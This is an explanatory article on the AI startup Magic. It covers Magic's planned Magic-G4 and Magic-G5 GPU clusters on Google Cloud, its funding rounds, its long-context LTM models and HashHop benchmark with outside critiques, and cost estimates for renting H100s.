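# Magic's Magic-G4 and Magic-G5 supercomputers on Google Cloud

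## Magic, the August 2024 announcement and the money behind it

Magic, a San Francisco startup that develops artificial intelligence (AI) for writing software, announced on 29 August 2024 that it was building two supercomputers, Magic-G4 and Magic-G5, to train AI models. Both were being built on Google Cloud, Google's business of renting out computing power. Magic-G4 was to run on NVIDIA's H100, the leading data-centre chip of 2023 and 2024. Magic-G5 was to run on the GB200 NVL72, a rack that links 72 chips of NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell. The blog post containing the announcement, *100M Token Context Windows* (2024), also disclosed a $320 million investment in Magic and a model that could take in 100 million tokens of text at once. At the time, Magic had 23 people and no product on sale.

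### The company

Eric Steinberger and Sebastian De Ro founded Magic in 2022. Steinberger became chief executive and De Ro chief technology officer, according to *Magic* (2023), a post by CapitalG, the investment fund that led the company's first large funding round. Steinberger had studied computer science at Cambridge, worked as a researcher at Facebook's AI laboratory, FAIR, and started ClimateScience.org, which teaches children about climate change. These details come from the press release for the round, in Venture Capital Access Online's *Magic.dev Raises $28 Million To Build AI Software Engineer* (2023).

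Magic is a public benefit corporation, an American type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. According to the press release, its purpose was to build and safely deploy "aligned, superhuman AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle essentially any intellectual task, and "aligned" means that the AI does what people intend.

Magic first described a more modest product, an "AI colleague" for programmers that would take requests in ordinary language, learn the context of a software project and make complex changes to it. Magic saw the two goals as connected. On its website, quoted in PYMNTS's *Ex-Google CEO Schmidt Joins Magic’s $320 Million Raise to Develop AI Coding*, the company argued that the most promising route to safe AGI was to automate code generation and AI research. The automated researchers would then improve the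 models and solve alignment more reliably than people could alone. According to *Founder Eric Steinberger on Magic’s Counterintuitive Approach to Pursuing AGI*, a podcast page by Sequoia Capital, a later investor in Magic, Steinberger concluded in 2022 that AGI was closer than he had thought, and started the company to automate the software engineering needed to reach it.

Steinberger also believed that Magic had to train its own large models, which is what the supercomputers are for. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-AI coding startup Magic seeks $1.5-billion valuation in new funding round* (2024), only a few coding startups had trained their own, which is expensive because of the data, chips and electricity required.

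### What it means to build a supercomputer in the cloud

Companies train and run most large AI models on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do many simple calculations in parallel. One GPU is far too slow to train a large model, so developers connect thousands of them into a cluster, often called a supercomputer, to work on a single training run. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and a one-exaflops cluster performs a billion billion of them per second.

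A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often parts of words. Its context window is the number of tokens it can take into account at once. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Inference is running a trained model for its users. It also requires GPUs, and more of them when the context is long.

A startup that "builds" a supercomputer on a cloud provider's hardware rents the data centre, chips and network from the provider, which owns them. SiliconANGLE's *AI coding assistant startup Magic closes $320M round* (2024) described a deal that would give Magic access to two systems hosted in Google Cloud. Google's technical wording also points to a rental. In *Magic partners with Google Cloud to train frontier-scale LLMs*, Amin Vahdat (2024) wrote that Magic would build Magic-G4 from "A3 Mega VMs". A VM, or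 virtual machine, is a computer that software sets up on the provider's physical server for a customer to rent.

Magic's own work was mostly on software and operations. The company said it had written its whole training and inference system from scratch, and it was hiring engineers to work under or alongside Ben Chess, who had led supercomputing at OpenAI. Renting makes it harder for outsiders to learn about a cluster, because a tenant doesn't need to buy land or order chips in its own name and can often expand, shrink or give up the cluster without announcing it.

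### The three companies' statements

Most of Magic's post was about models with long context windows. The company described the new machines in one sentence, followed it with quotations from three executives, and mentioned the machines again in a hiring notice at the end. In the first sentence, Magic named the chips for each machine and cited an "ability to scale to tens of thousands of Blackwell GPUs over time". In the hiring notice, it presented this as a plan, writing that it would scale up to tens of thousands of GB200s. Steinberger's two reasons for the deal were that the GB200 system would make training and inference more efficient and that Google Cloud offered "the fastest timeline to scale".

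Google published its statement the same day. Vahdat, then the head of machine learning and cloud AI at Google Cloud, described Google as Magic's "preferred cloud provider", which allows for other providers. He wrote that the two computers would reach 160 exaflops and that Magic would be among the first customers to move to Blackwell chips when Google Cloud began to offer them, which he expected early in 2025. He also quoted Steinberger thanking Google's team for its support "as we started ramping up", which suggests that Magic was already using some of Google's capacity. The rest of the post is largely advertisement, in which Vahdat described 13 other startups that used Google Cloud.

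Magic's post quoted Ian Buck, NVIDIA's vice president for large-scale and high-performance computing. Buck mentioned only Magic-G5, which he said would draw on "one of the largest installations" of the GB200 NVL72 to date. Google Cloud did not yet offer the hardware, so he must have meant a planned installation, and he gave no figure for its size.

None of the three companies gave the number of GPUs in Magic-G4, or a firm number for Magic-G5. They also did not say where the machines would be, what Magic would pay, how long the contract would run or when either machine would be complete. Vahdat's "early next year" was when Google expected to have Blackwell chips for its customers in general, not a delivery date for Magic-G5. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, noted at the time that the companies had released no further technical specifications.

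### Funding up to August 2024

Magic announced a $23 million Series A, its first large round of venture capital, on 6 February 2023. CapitalG, the growth fund of Google's parent company Alphabet, led the round. Former GitHub chief executive Nat Friedman, investor Elad Gil and the venture firm Amplify Partners also invested. Magic said it had raised $28 million in total, so about $5 million must have come in earlier.

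A year later, in February 2024, Magic raised a $117 million Series B, bringing its total funding to about $145 million. NFDG Ventures, the fund of Friedman and Daniel Gross, led the round, and CapitalG and Gil invested again, according to McKay in *Magic AI Secures $117 Million to Build an AI Software Engineer*. The data firm PitchBook valued the company at $500 million after the round.

Three people told Reuters that by July Magic was in talks to raise over $200 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion, three times the February figure. They said that the trading firm Jane Street was likely to take part, and that Magic had no revenue and no product for sale. Magic declined to comment.

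The price looks less odd compared with the valuations of similar companies. Cognition, the developer of the coding assistant Devin, had raised $175 million at a $2 billion valuation. Poolside, a Paris startup that, like Magic, was training its own models and had no product on the market, was reportedly in talks to raise money at the same valuation. Investors pointed to GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, which had 1.3 million paying subscribers, as proof that customers would pay for such tools.

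The round Magic disclosed on 29 August was larger than the one Reuters had described. The new investors in the $320 million round were former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, Jane Street, the venture firm Sequoia and the software company Atlassian, "among others". Friedman and Gross, Gil and CapitalG invested again. Magic did not publish a valuation, so the $1.5 billion figure comes from Reuters' unnamed sources, who were describing talks that had not yet closed.

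Twenty thousand GPUs, about the fewest that "tens of thousands" could mean, run for 175 million GPU-hours in a year. If Magic had spent all $320 million on renting them for a year, it could have paid at most about $1.83 per GPU-hour, with nothing left for salaries or data. Nobody outside the deal knows the real price, but a cluster of that size would have used up the new money quickly, and Magic would have had to raise or earn more to run Magic-G5 at full scale. This probably explains the words "over time".

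### Why the totals differ

Press reports from the time of the announcement put Magic's total funding at $465 million, while later sources put it at $515 million. The known rounds add up to the lower figure ($145 million plus $320 million). PYMNTS attributed that figure to Magic's own post, and Data Center Dynamics and Adhikari's *AI Startup Magic Raises $465M, Introduces 100M Token Context Models* also used it. But a copy of the post archived in March 2025 gives the total as $515 million.

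Magic most likely edited the post. It left the $320 million figure unchanged, so the extra $50 million doesn't belong to any round the company has described. Late investors may have added it after August, or Magic may have started counting money it had previously left out. The new total was in use by 14 January 2025, when a Swedish shareholder cited it.

### Alphabet on both sides

Alphabet owns Google, whose cloud business was to supply both computers. Alphabet's fund CapitalG had led Magic's Series A and invested in both later rounds. CapitalG partner Jill Chase joined Magic's board in 2023. Tech.eu's *CapitalG makes series A bet on Austrian/British AI assistant startup Magic.dev* (2023) pointed to Alphabet's strategic interest, when Alphabet's leaders were wary of OpenAI. CapitalG calls itself independent, though it offers the companies it backs advice from Google's engineers and sales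 staff.

Some of the money that CapitalG invested could thus have returned to Alphabet as rent for GPUs. The amount cannot be determined because the companies disclosed neither CapitalG's share of the rounds nor the price of the cloud contract. Alphabet's role as both investor and supplier makes the deal weaker evidence of outside confidence in Magic than a contract with an unconnected supplier would have been. It does not prove that Magic got special terms, or that Magic chose Google for any reason other than the speed that Steinberger mentioned.

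### The money since 2024

The Swedish shareholder was Flat Capital (2025), an investment company founded by Nina Siemiatkowski and Sebastian Siemiatkowski, the co-founder and chief executive of the payments firm Klarna. It bought Magic shares for about 9 million kronor, or somewhat less than $1 million. These were existing shares, so the money went to an earlier shareholder rather than to Magic.

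Flat Capital's published accounts contain a hint of a later deal. *Interim report Jan* (2026), which covers the period to 30 June 2026, groups the company's small unlisted holdings by valuation method. Magic is one of six holdings valued at the price of their most recent transaction, which must have taken place within the past 12 months. Nineteen others, which presumably had no such recent price, are in a separate group. Flat Capital's own purchase was almost a year and a half old by then, too old to qualify. If the company applied its rule correctly, somebody bought shares in Magic after the middle of 2025.

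That could have been a new funding round or another sale between shareholders. The price is also unclear from the accounts, because Flat Capital gave no separate figure for Magic. It valued the six holdings together at 38.7 million kronor, having paid 32.1 million for them.

Magic published its next long research update, *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, on 8 September 2026 and did not mention new funding in it. The company had still not released a model, and it described itself as "likely the smallest team in the world training trillion parameter models".

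## The models the computers were meant to train

Magic wanted the computing power for models that could read a customer's entire codebase before changing any of it, which it named LTM, for Long-Term Memory. The first, LTM-1, dates from 6 June 2023, according to LLM Reference, a website that tracks language models. Its context window was 5 million tokens, which the data-software company Kanaries put at about 500,000 lines of code, or 5,000 files. At the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 had versions with context windows of 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, according to a dataset from the research group Epoch AI. Magic called the design a "Long-term Memory Network", McKay reported, but published no technical description of it.

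LTM-2-mini, which Magic presented in its August 2024 post, had a context window 20 times as long. It could hold 100 million tokens, equivalent to about 10 million lines of code or 750 novels. Magic argued that a model can learn from both its training and its context, and that training had dominated only because contexts were short. Private code is normally missing from a model's training data, so the model can learn it only from the context. If the window can hold all of a company's code, documentation and libraries, nobody has to choose which files to show the model.

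### Why long contexts are expensive

Most language models are transformers, which handle their context through attention. For every token in the context, each layer stores two sets of numbers, a key and a value. To produce the next token, the model compares a new set of numbers, the query, with all the stored keys, and the closeness of each match determines how much the corresponding value contributes. Doubling the context therefore doubles the comparisons for each new token. The model also makes these comparisons for every token it reads, so a document twice as long takes about four times as much computation for attention.

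The stored keys and values, known as the KV cache, also take up memory. Magic worked out how much for Llama 3.1 405B, a large model whose weights Meta had published that summer. The model has 126 layers. Each layer stores 8 groups of keys and values per token, with 128 numbers in a key and 128 in a value, and each number takes 2 bytes. The final 2 counts keys and values separately:

126 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes × 2 = 516,096 bytes per token

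That is about half a megabyte for a token whose text takes up only a few bytes. A context of 100 million tokens would need about 51 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single user's context would fill about 640 H100s, not counting the memory for the model itself.

The number of arithmetic operations grows in the same way. Magic estimated the operations Llama's attention needs per output token as layers × attention heads × dimensions per head × context length × 2. Llama 3.1 405B has 128 attention heads, so at 100 million tokens the formula gives about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per token. The rest of the model needs roughly two operations per parameter, or 8 × 10¹¹, so attention would need about 500 times as many operations as everything else.

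Magic claimed that LTM-2-mini's substitute for attention needed roughly one-thousandth as much computation as Llama's attention at this length, and "a small fraction" of one H100's memory per user. Magic expected the larger LTM-2 to need twice as much computation for context as the mini version, or about 1/500 as much as Llama. These figures cover only the computation that grows with the context. Magic did not publish the method, so outsiders cannot check the figures.

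The memory claim is at least physically possible. In the example code in Magic's *HashHop Long Context Evaluation* (2024), a token is about three characters long, so 100 million tokens are about 300 megabytes of plain text, less than half a percent of an H100's memory. A transformer's cache is much larger because it stores a detailed record of every token in every layer. Magic had to show that a model could store far less than that and still retrieve the relevant information.

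### The HashHop test

Developers often tested long context windows with "needle in a haystack", in which they hid an unrelated sentence in a long text and asked the model for the fact in it. Magic's example was a sentence about two people having coffee, placed in a novel about whales. Such a sentence stands out, so a model can learn to keep whatever looks odd and discard the rest. Magic objected that a model with a small, fixed-size memory could pass the test this way and still fail on real work.

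Its replacement, HashHop, uses random strings of letters, which Magic calls hashes. The prompt is a long, shuffled list of pairs. A tiny version might contain `Tqe → Hma`, `Kfw → Bzo`, `Rud → Pje` and `Bzo → Tqe`. Given the starting string `Kfw` and asked for three hops, the model should answer `Bzo`, `Tqe`, `Hma`. The pair `Rud → Pje` is a distractor. All the pairs look equally meaningless, so none stands out as important. Random strings also cannot be compressed, so the model has to store them all in full. Magic compared the chains to code, where one variable may take its value from another that comes from an imported library.

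In the easier form of the test, the model writes out every step. In the harder form, it has to go straight from the first string to the last, making the intermediate connections internally. Magic released the test's code. *RecurFormer* (2024), a paper from outside Magic on replacing part of a transformer's attention, used HashHop to measure how a model's output changes with length. It scored each answer by how much of the chain was right before the first mistake.

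Magic reported that, with the steps written out, recall for chains of one to six hops was 100% at every context length tested up to 32 million tokens, 95% at 50 million, and between 85% and 95% at 100 million. Longer chains did no worse than shorter ones, so the length of the context seems to have caused the errors. For two hops in one jump, recall was the same up to 50 million tokens but 80% at 100 million. Magic said performance got worse with three or more hops in one jump but gave no figures.

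All the scores are multiples of five, which would fit a test with 20 questions per setting, although Magic did not give the number of questions and may have rounded. With 20 questions, the difference between 85% and 95% would be two answers. Magic attributed the results to "the LTM architecture" trained on hashes, and it is not clear that the model was LTM-2-mini.

### From random strings to code

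A HashHop question contains the exact string to look up, and the answer is always somewhere in the context, but a programmer who asks for a new feature doesn't provide a string to search for. The model has to work out which files matter and how they depend on one another, then write new code that isn't in any of them. A high HashHop score shows that the model retained the information in its context, which is necessary for this kind of work but far from sufficient.

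Results on other models suggest that the gap is large. Yen, Gao and colleagues (2024) warned in *HELMET* that it was unclear whether synthetic tests such as needle in a haystack reflected the varied ways people use long contexts. In *Evaluating Long Context (Reasoning) Ability*, nrehiew built a code-editing test with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and looked for the longest input at which each model still performed well. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro performed well up to the full 128,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4's limit was between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, and that of Kimi K2, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was below 32,000, although developers were advertising near-perfect recall over much longer inputs. *LEAPS* (2026) reported that by October 2026 commercial models had nearly perfect scores on simple recall at 512,000 tokens, and introduced a harder test for this reason.

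Magic's post also cited RULER, an established set of long-context tests from which Magic had taken the idea of chains, but reported no RULER scores. Its evidence on coding consisted of two demonstrations by a prototype that Magic had trained to turn written requests into code changes. The prototype was several orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models of the time. In one demonstration, it built a calculator using a custom user-interface framework supplied only in its context. In the other, it worked without human help to add a password strength meter to Documenso, an open-source application for signing documents.

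Magic wrote that the prototype's coding was "not good enough yet" and that the prototype produced "the occasional reasonable output", so the demonstrations were selected successes. It also said that the request for the password meter was more specific than a real one would be, and that many web applications have such a meter. The demonstrations show that the prototype could use unfamiliar code in its context. Magic did not say how long the context was in either case, so they do not show that it could do this across millions of tokens.

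### Outside attempts

Magic did not offer access to its LTM models, so critics outside the company tested the HashHop benchmark instead. *Reaching 1B context length with RAG*, by Alonso and Millidge of Zyphra, another AI startup, describes a system that solved HashHop at up to 1 billion tokens without a long-context model. It used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program picks out relevant pieces of text and passes only those to a language model. The search program linked pieces that had a hash in common and followed the links outward from the starting string. It then passed 65 pieces, a few thousand tokens in all, to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The search ran on an ordinary processor.

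The system came close to Magic's scores up to 16 million tokens and beat them at 50 million and 100 million. The evidence for the longest inputs is thin because Alonso and Millidge used only 15 to 40 questions at each length from 100 million tokens up. A standard RAG system, which searches only for text resembling the question, failed at anything beyond one hop. Magic had criticised needle-in-a-haystack tests partly because RAG could appear to succeed at them, but its own test had the same weakness when RAG used a suitable search. Alonso and Millidge also pointed out that Magic had probably trained its model on the task, whereas GPT-4o-mini needed only a few examples in the prompt.

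*Reverse Engineering a $500M Mystery* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes an even simpler solution. Ordinary models split each hash into several tokens and have to match one sequence of tokens to another. The article's author gave each hash its own token, which reduced the task to a table lookup, and got 100% at every length up to 10 million tokens. The author agreed with a reader's comment that a plain text search would probably do as well. In the article's comparison, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 100% at 1,000 tokens to 4% at 1 million. HashHop was therefore hard for a general-purpose model that had to read the hashes as text, and Magic's scores remain impressive if its model did that. The author acknowledged having no way to know whether Magic's method was similar to the article's.

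The author also imitated both coding demonstrations, using a small search model and a small open-weight coding model with about 1.7 billion parameters between them. The imitations were easier in at least one respect, because the password meter was added to a mock-up rather than to Documenso itself. The search model's accuracy on exact names also dropped from 100% to 70% when the author increased the number of functions it searched from 2,000 to 20,000. Still, the imitations make it hard to treat Magic's two demonstrations as evidence for a 100-million-token window, because a system with a short window could produce something similar.

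### The failed scale-ups and the turn to efficiency

In August 2024, Magic wrote that it was "now training a large LTM-2 model" on its new supercomputer, which was probably an early part of Magic-G4. Steinberger said on Sequoia Capital's podcast that reliability on long tasks was the main unsolved problem and that solving it would take more computation while the model was in use. The episode included a bonus segment titled "200M token context announcement", but Magic has not published results for more than 100 million tokens.

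Magic did not announce a finished LTM-2. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) partly explains why. In late 2024 the company had trained a small model designed for very long contexts, and its first attempts to scale up pretraining "kept blowing up in a wide variety of ways". The paper does not use the name LTM-2, but the date and the long-context design make it very likely that this is what happened to LTM-2.

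The company concluded that it first needed a stable foundation, so it worked on fixing bugs, on rules for adjusting training settings as models grow, and on training with low-precision numbers without losing quality. It then looked for ways to get more out of each unit of computation. To test an idea, Magic trained three models of different sizes, the largest with about 100 times the compute of the smallest, and kept the change only if the trend suggested it would help at full scale. Many changes that improved tiny models did not improve big ones. The eventual gains came from tens of changes to the architecture, the training method and the data.

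Magic calls its main models V2 to V5. The table shows the compute for each run and Magic's estimate of how efficient its methods were relative to V2's. An efficiency of 10 means a model needs a tenth of the compute to make equally good predictions. V4's efficiency is the product of the gains Magic published for V3 and V4.

| Run | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Efficiency relative to V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
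| V2 | Late 2024 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1 |
| V3 | Early 2026 | 3.85 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 |
| V4 | July 2026 | 1.91 × 10²⁴ | About 21 |
| V5 | September 2026 | 1.63 × 10²⁴ | 505 |

V2 may be LTM-2, though Magic has not said so. V3 came more than a year later and used over five times as much compute, but was less than twice as efficient. Nearly all the improvement came in 2026, including a 24-fold gain between July and September. V5, the best of the four, used less than half as much compute as V3.

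The compute totals are estimates from a standard formula, 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters active for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. One multiplication and one addition happen when the model makes a prediction, and about four more operations happen when training corrects the model. Magic gave N and D for its competitors' models but not for its own, so readers cannot recalculate the figures in the table.

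### The comparison with DeepSeek V4 Pro

Magic compared V5 with the best base models that outsiders can download. A base model has been through pretraining but none of the later stages. Such models respond erratically to questions, so Magic measured how well they predicted text that it had tried to keep out of V5's training data. Scores are in bits per byte, and lower is better. The better a model predicts the text, the fewer bits a computer needs to store it using those predictions. At 0.2 bits per byte, a file of 1,000 bytes would shrink to 200 bits, or 25 bytes. Counting per byte makes the comparison fair between models that divide text into tokens differently.

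On private code, a smaller version of V5 scored 0.202, the same as the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. The smaller V5 used 1.58 × 10²³ FLOP, about half the pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020, while DeepSeek V4 Pro used 9.67 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 61 times as much. Magic reported a ratio of 48 because it based its estimate on a curve fitted to several V5 models rather than on this pair alone. The ratio was 45 on recent research papers and 127 on worked solutions to maths problems. The full-size V5 scored better than every open base model in the comparison on all three kinds of text.

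To make these comparisons fairer, Magic removed documents that overlapped with its own training data, though it could not do this for its rivals. It also had the company Fireworks verify the rivals' scores. But Magic chose the tests, and part of the private code was its own codebase. Magic had also deliberately given less weight to subjects such as local news and sport, whereas DeepSeek trained a general-purpose model, so some of the 48-fold saving must come from specialisation rather than better methods. Against NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the saving on the maths solutions was only 15-fold. Magic estimated that the newer Kimi K3 was 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, which would cut its lead over Moonshot on private code from 31-fold to about 12-fold.

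Good prediction does not guarantee a good finished model either, so Magic gave V5 a short course of reinforcement learning and then tested it on 400 private competition maths problems. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The smaller V5, which had matched DeepSeek V4 Pro on private code, solved 31% of the maths problems, against 65% for DeepSeek's finished model. The full-size V5 solved 72%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved all of them. Magic's rivals had presumably spent far more on reinforcement learning, so its models may have had room to improve.

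### Release, and the context windows of public models

Magic wrote in September 2026 that it was looking forward to "releasing the thing". As of its last check on 1 December 2026, LLM Reference still listed LTM-2-mini, from August 2024, as the company's latest model. There is no sign that Magic has released LTM-2 or any of the models from V3 to V5.

When Magic announced its 100-million-token window, Google's Gemini had the longest among the well-known commercial models, at 2 million. Leading models have stayed close to that. In March 2026, as the programmer Simon Willison noted, Anthropic made 1 million tokens generally available for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 at its standard price, while Google and OpenAI charged extra for long prompts, starting at 200,000 tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 272,000 for GPT-5.4. Newer models have since replaced these, but *LEAPS* had to cut documents to 512,000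 tokens so that the commercial models would accept them, which suggests that windows were still of a similar order in October. Magic's figure is still about 100 times what a customer can typically buy.

Other developers have published methods for reducing the memory and computation that long contexts require. At 1 million tokens, DeepSeek V4 Pro needs 10% of the KV cache and 27% of the computation per token that its predecessor, V3.2, needed, according to a passage from DeepSeek's paper that Willison quoted. Coding tools can also avoid long contexts by letting a model search a codebase and open only the files it needs. *Reverse Engineering a $500M Mystery* suggested that this was one reason for Magic's long silence.

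In September 2026 Magic called its work on long contexts "quite mature" and said it planned to use long contexts to let AI agents keep learning after their release. But it did not state a context window for V3, V4 or V5, so it is unknown whether any of them can take in 100 million tokens.

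## Magic-G4: the H100 machine

In Google's post, Vahdat identified Magic-G4's hardware as A3 Mega, which is the most specific detail published about the system. A3 Mega is a standard Google Cloud product, so its specifications are public, but the number of machines Magic planned to rent has not been published.

### The hardware

Each A3 Mega machine has eight H100s with a total of 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, plus 1,872 gigabytes of ordinary memory, according to Google Cloud's documentation. In April 2024, Google Cloud said the machines would have twice the GPU-to-GPU network bandwidth of its earlier A3 machines and would be generally available the following month. Magic could therefore have rented them for months before it announced Magic-G4.

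Inside a machine, the eight GPUs communicate over NVLink, NVIDIA's short-range connection. Lockwood, whose website collects specifications of supercomputing hardware, lists each H100's NVLink speed as 450 gigabytes per second in each direction. Between machines, data travels over an ordinary data-centre network. An A3 Mega has nine network cards that together carry up to 1,800 gigabits per second, which is consistent with one 200-gigabit card for each GPU and a ninth for all other traffic. Each GPU would then have 25 gigabytes per second to other machines, an eighteenth of its NVLink speed.

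Google reduces the delay with GPUDirect-TCPXO. According to Google Cloud's *Create an A3 Mega, A3 High, or A3 Edge instance with GPUDirect*, this technique moves data directly from a GPU's memory to the network card, bypassing the machine's processor and main memory.

The network matters because GPUs training one model have to keep exchanging results. In the simplest arrangement, every machine holds a full copy of the model and works on different text. After each step, the machines average their corrections to the model's parameters, and none can start the next step until it has the average. If the model has 30 billion parameters and each correction takes 2 bytes, the corrections total 60 gigabytes. With the usual averaging method, each machine sends almost twice that, about 120 gigabytes. Eight network cards at 25 gigabytes per second each need at least 0.6 seconds to send it, or 1.2 seconds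 at half the bandwidth, and a training run has many thousands of steps. Engineers can hide some of the delay by sending the first corrections while the GPUs are still computing the rest, but one slow connection can hold up the whole cluster. If a model is too large for one machine, the machines also have to exchange data within each step.

When Google introduced the A3 family, Converge Digest reported that Google's network could connect tens of thousands of GPUs. Magic also worked on GPU networking. In *HPC Networking Lead*, a job advertisement that was online in June 2025, Magic sought someone to lead work on its own version of NCCL, NVIDIA's software for communication between GPUs. The company wanted experience with RoCE and InfiniBand, two common types of fast network, rather than with Google's TCPXO, so the ad isn't evidence for A3 Mega in particular.

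An H100's speed depends on numerical precision, or how many bits it uses for each number. NVIDIA lists 34 trillion operations per second at 64 bits, the precision of traditional scientific computing. Lockwood lists 989 trillion for the chip's matrix units at 16 bits, long the usual precision for training language models. A thousand A3 Megas, with 8,000 H100s, would therefore have a theoretical maximum of 7.9 exaflops at 16 bits.

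### Which machine had the 8,000 H100s?

The figure of 8,000 comes from the hiring notice at the end of Magic's August 2024 post: "We are 23 people (+ 8000 H100s)". Magic did not say which cluster the chips were in. They could have been the H100s in Magic-G4, those in an earlier machine, or all the H100s the company was renting at the time.

The 8,000 figure is presumably Magic's total number of H100s, since 23 was the size of its whole staff. Magic gave both numbers in the present tense, whereas Vahdat wrote that Magic "will build" Magic-G4. Magic also said it was already training LTM-2 on "our new supercomputer", and in the next sentence called Magic-G4 and Magic-G5 "our next two supercomputers". Read literally, these statements describe three machines, with most or all of the 8,000 H100s in the one that had no published name.

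But the new supercomputer could have been the first part of Magic-G4. Magic was probably using some of Google's capacity by then, and it would be odd for such a small company to finish one H100 cluster and immediately begin another. Magic may have written loosely about a machine that Google was delivering in stages. The phrase "next two" makes this less likely, though.

Journalists interpreted the post differently. Data Center Dynamics wrote that Magic "claims to have 8,000 H100s in its possession" and did not connect them to either machine. AI News' *Magic Unveils LTM-2-mini, Partners with Google & NVIDIA* described three machines, a newly built one for LTM-2 and two still to come. TelecomTV's *Magic casts its AI spell with Google Cloud’s help* mentioned the 8,000 chips directly after Magic-G4, so readers could easily assume they were that machine's chips. It also said that Magic had them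 "in stock" and that each cost between $25,000 and $40,000. At those prices, 8,000 would cost $200 million to $320 million, and Magic had raised only about $145 million before the August round, so it was almost certainly renting them.

By 2026 the job site Inference Jobs was stating, without a source, that Magic "operates 8,000 NVIDIA H100s on Google Cloud". Magic's 2024 post did not say the 8,000 chips were on Google Cloud. The site also said that Magic "owns its GPU allocation outright", which is hard to reconcile with a cloud rental. It probably embellished Magic's post rather than reporting new information.

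### The cost of renting 8,000 H100s

Running 8,000 GPUs for a year takes about 70 million GPU-hours. H100 prices were falling quickly in 2024. In Latent Space's *$2 H100s*, Eugene Cheah, the founder of a company that hosts AI models, reported that customers could rent small numbers of H100s for days or weeks at $1 to $2 an hour in August 2024. NVIDIA had projected $4 an hour in its marketing. Willison (2024) listed the causes Cheah gave, including customers reselling reserved capacity and fewer new companies building foundation models.

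A cluster of 8,000 GPUs with fast connections would probably have cost more per hour than a few leftover machines. Crosley (2025), in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*, cited an index of rental prices that stood at $3.06 in September 2024. A year would have cost:

- $140 million at $2 per GPU-hour
- $214 million at $3.06
- $280 million at $4

These sums assume that Magic paid for every hour and that the price covered the processors, storage and network. Google's list price is much higher. CloudPrice's *a3-megagpu-8g* listed a minimum price of $67,316 a month per machine in May 2026, or about $11.50 per GPU-hour. A thousand machines would cost $808 million a year at that rate, but large customers normally negotiate discounts.

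At $3.06 per GPU-hour, the $145 million that Magic had raised before August would have paid for 8,000 H100s for about eight months, leaving nothing for salaries. Magic would have needed the new $320 million round to keep them longer, and that round would have covered a year with about a third left over. A second cluster of the same size would have brought the annual bill to $429 million, most of the $465 million Magic had reportedly raised. If Magic-G4 was a separate machine with thousands of H100s, Magic probably gave up the earlier cluster, rented one of the two only briefly, or got a much better price.

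### How long run V2 would have taken

V2, the late-2024 training run that may have been LTM-2, used 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. GPUs never reach their theoretical maximum in training, because they spend time fetching data from memory and waiting for one another. A common assumption for a well-run cluster is 40%. On 8,000 H100s at 16 bits, V2 would then have taken:

7.2 × 10²³ ÷ (8,000 × 9.894 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 227,000 seconds, or 2.6 days

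At $3.06 an hour, the rental would have cost about $1.5 million. Magic's compute figure leaves out attention and other work that depends on the length of the text. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, Magic put that work at less than half of the total, so including it would at most double the time, to a little over five days.

The cluster may have been in use for the rest of the year. V2 was one successful run, and Magic's early attempts to scale up kept failing. A run that fails after a week uses as many GPU-hours as a week of successful training, but Magic has published no compute figures for failed runs, the many small experiments that come before a large run, reinforcement learning, or inference. Magic also did not say which chips V2 ran on, so the run may not have used H100s.

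The same calculation for V2, V3, V4 and the full-size V5 gives a total of about 30 days on 8,000 H100s, spread over almost two years. Magic could therefore have done all its published pretraining on a much smaller cluster, so the results can't confirm that it had 8,000 H100s, let alone that they formed Magic-G4.

### Evidence that Magic-G4 existed

Magic very likely rented H100s from Google in 2024. The best evidence is Google's own post. In it, Google named the type of machine, which was already on sale, and quoted Magic as having started to use more capacity. The post does not show how many H100s Magic rented, or whether the cluster ever reached the size planned for Magic-G4.

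Magic described infrastructure with "thousands of GPUs" in its job advertisement *Software Engineer*, online in April 2026. It used almost the same words in *Distributed Systems Engineer*, online in March 2026, and in *Member of Technical Staff, Supercomputing Platform & Infrastructure*, also from 2026. None of the advertisements named a cluster. Some of the GPUs may have been outside Google Cloud, since Magic accepted experience with Amazon's, Microsoft's or Oracle's clouds as well as Google's, and one advertisement mentioned "cloud and hybrid environments".

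The phrase is also older than Magic-G4. In its *Senior Software Engineer* ad, Magic already wanted engineers to build systems with "1000's of GPU's". The ad apparently predates the February 2024 funding round, since it gives $28 million as the amount recently raised. H100s cost more than $4.70 an hour at times in 2023, according to Coinlive's repost of Cheah's essay. At that price, 2,000 of them would have used up the $28 million in about four months, so Magic was probably describing what it hoped to build. The 2026 ads are better evidence of a working cluster, since Magic had far more money by then and was training large models, but "thousands" could equally mean 2,000 GPUs or 8,000.

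Epoch AI kept a dataset of more than 500 GPU clusters, including planned ones, but has since replaced it with a database of data centres. It recorded whether each cluster was operating and rated how likely it was to exist roughly as described, lowering the rating when details had to be estimated. Its researchers searched the web for terms such as "AI supercomputer", used a language model to extract cluster names from the articles, and looked up each one by hand. Any entry for Magic-G4 would therefore probably rest on the August 2024 posts and the news stories about them, and a high rating would not be independent confirmation.

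A missing entry would also prove little, because Epoch AI estimated in its *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) that it had covered only 20% to 37% of all H100s. Its recommended download also left out clusters not known to be in a single location, and Magic has never said where Magic-G4 was.

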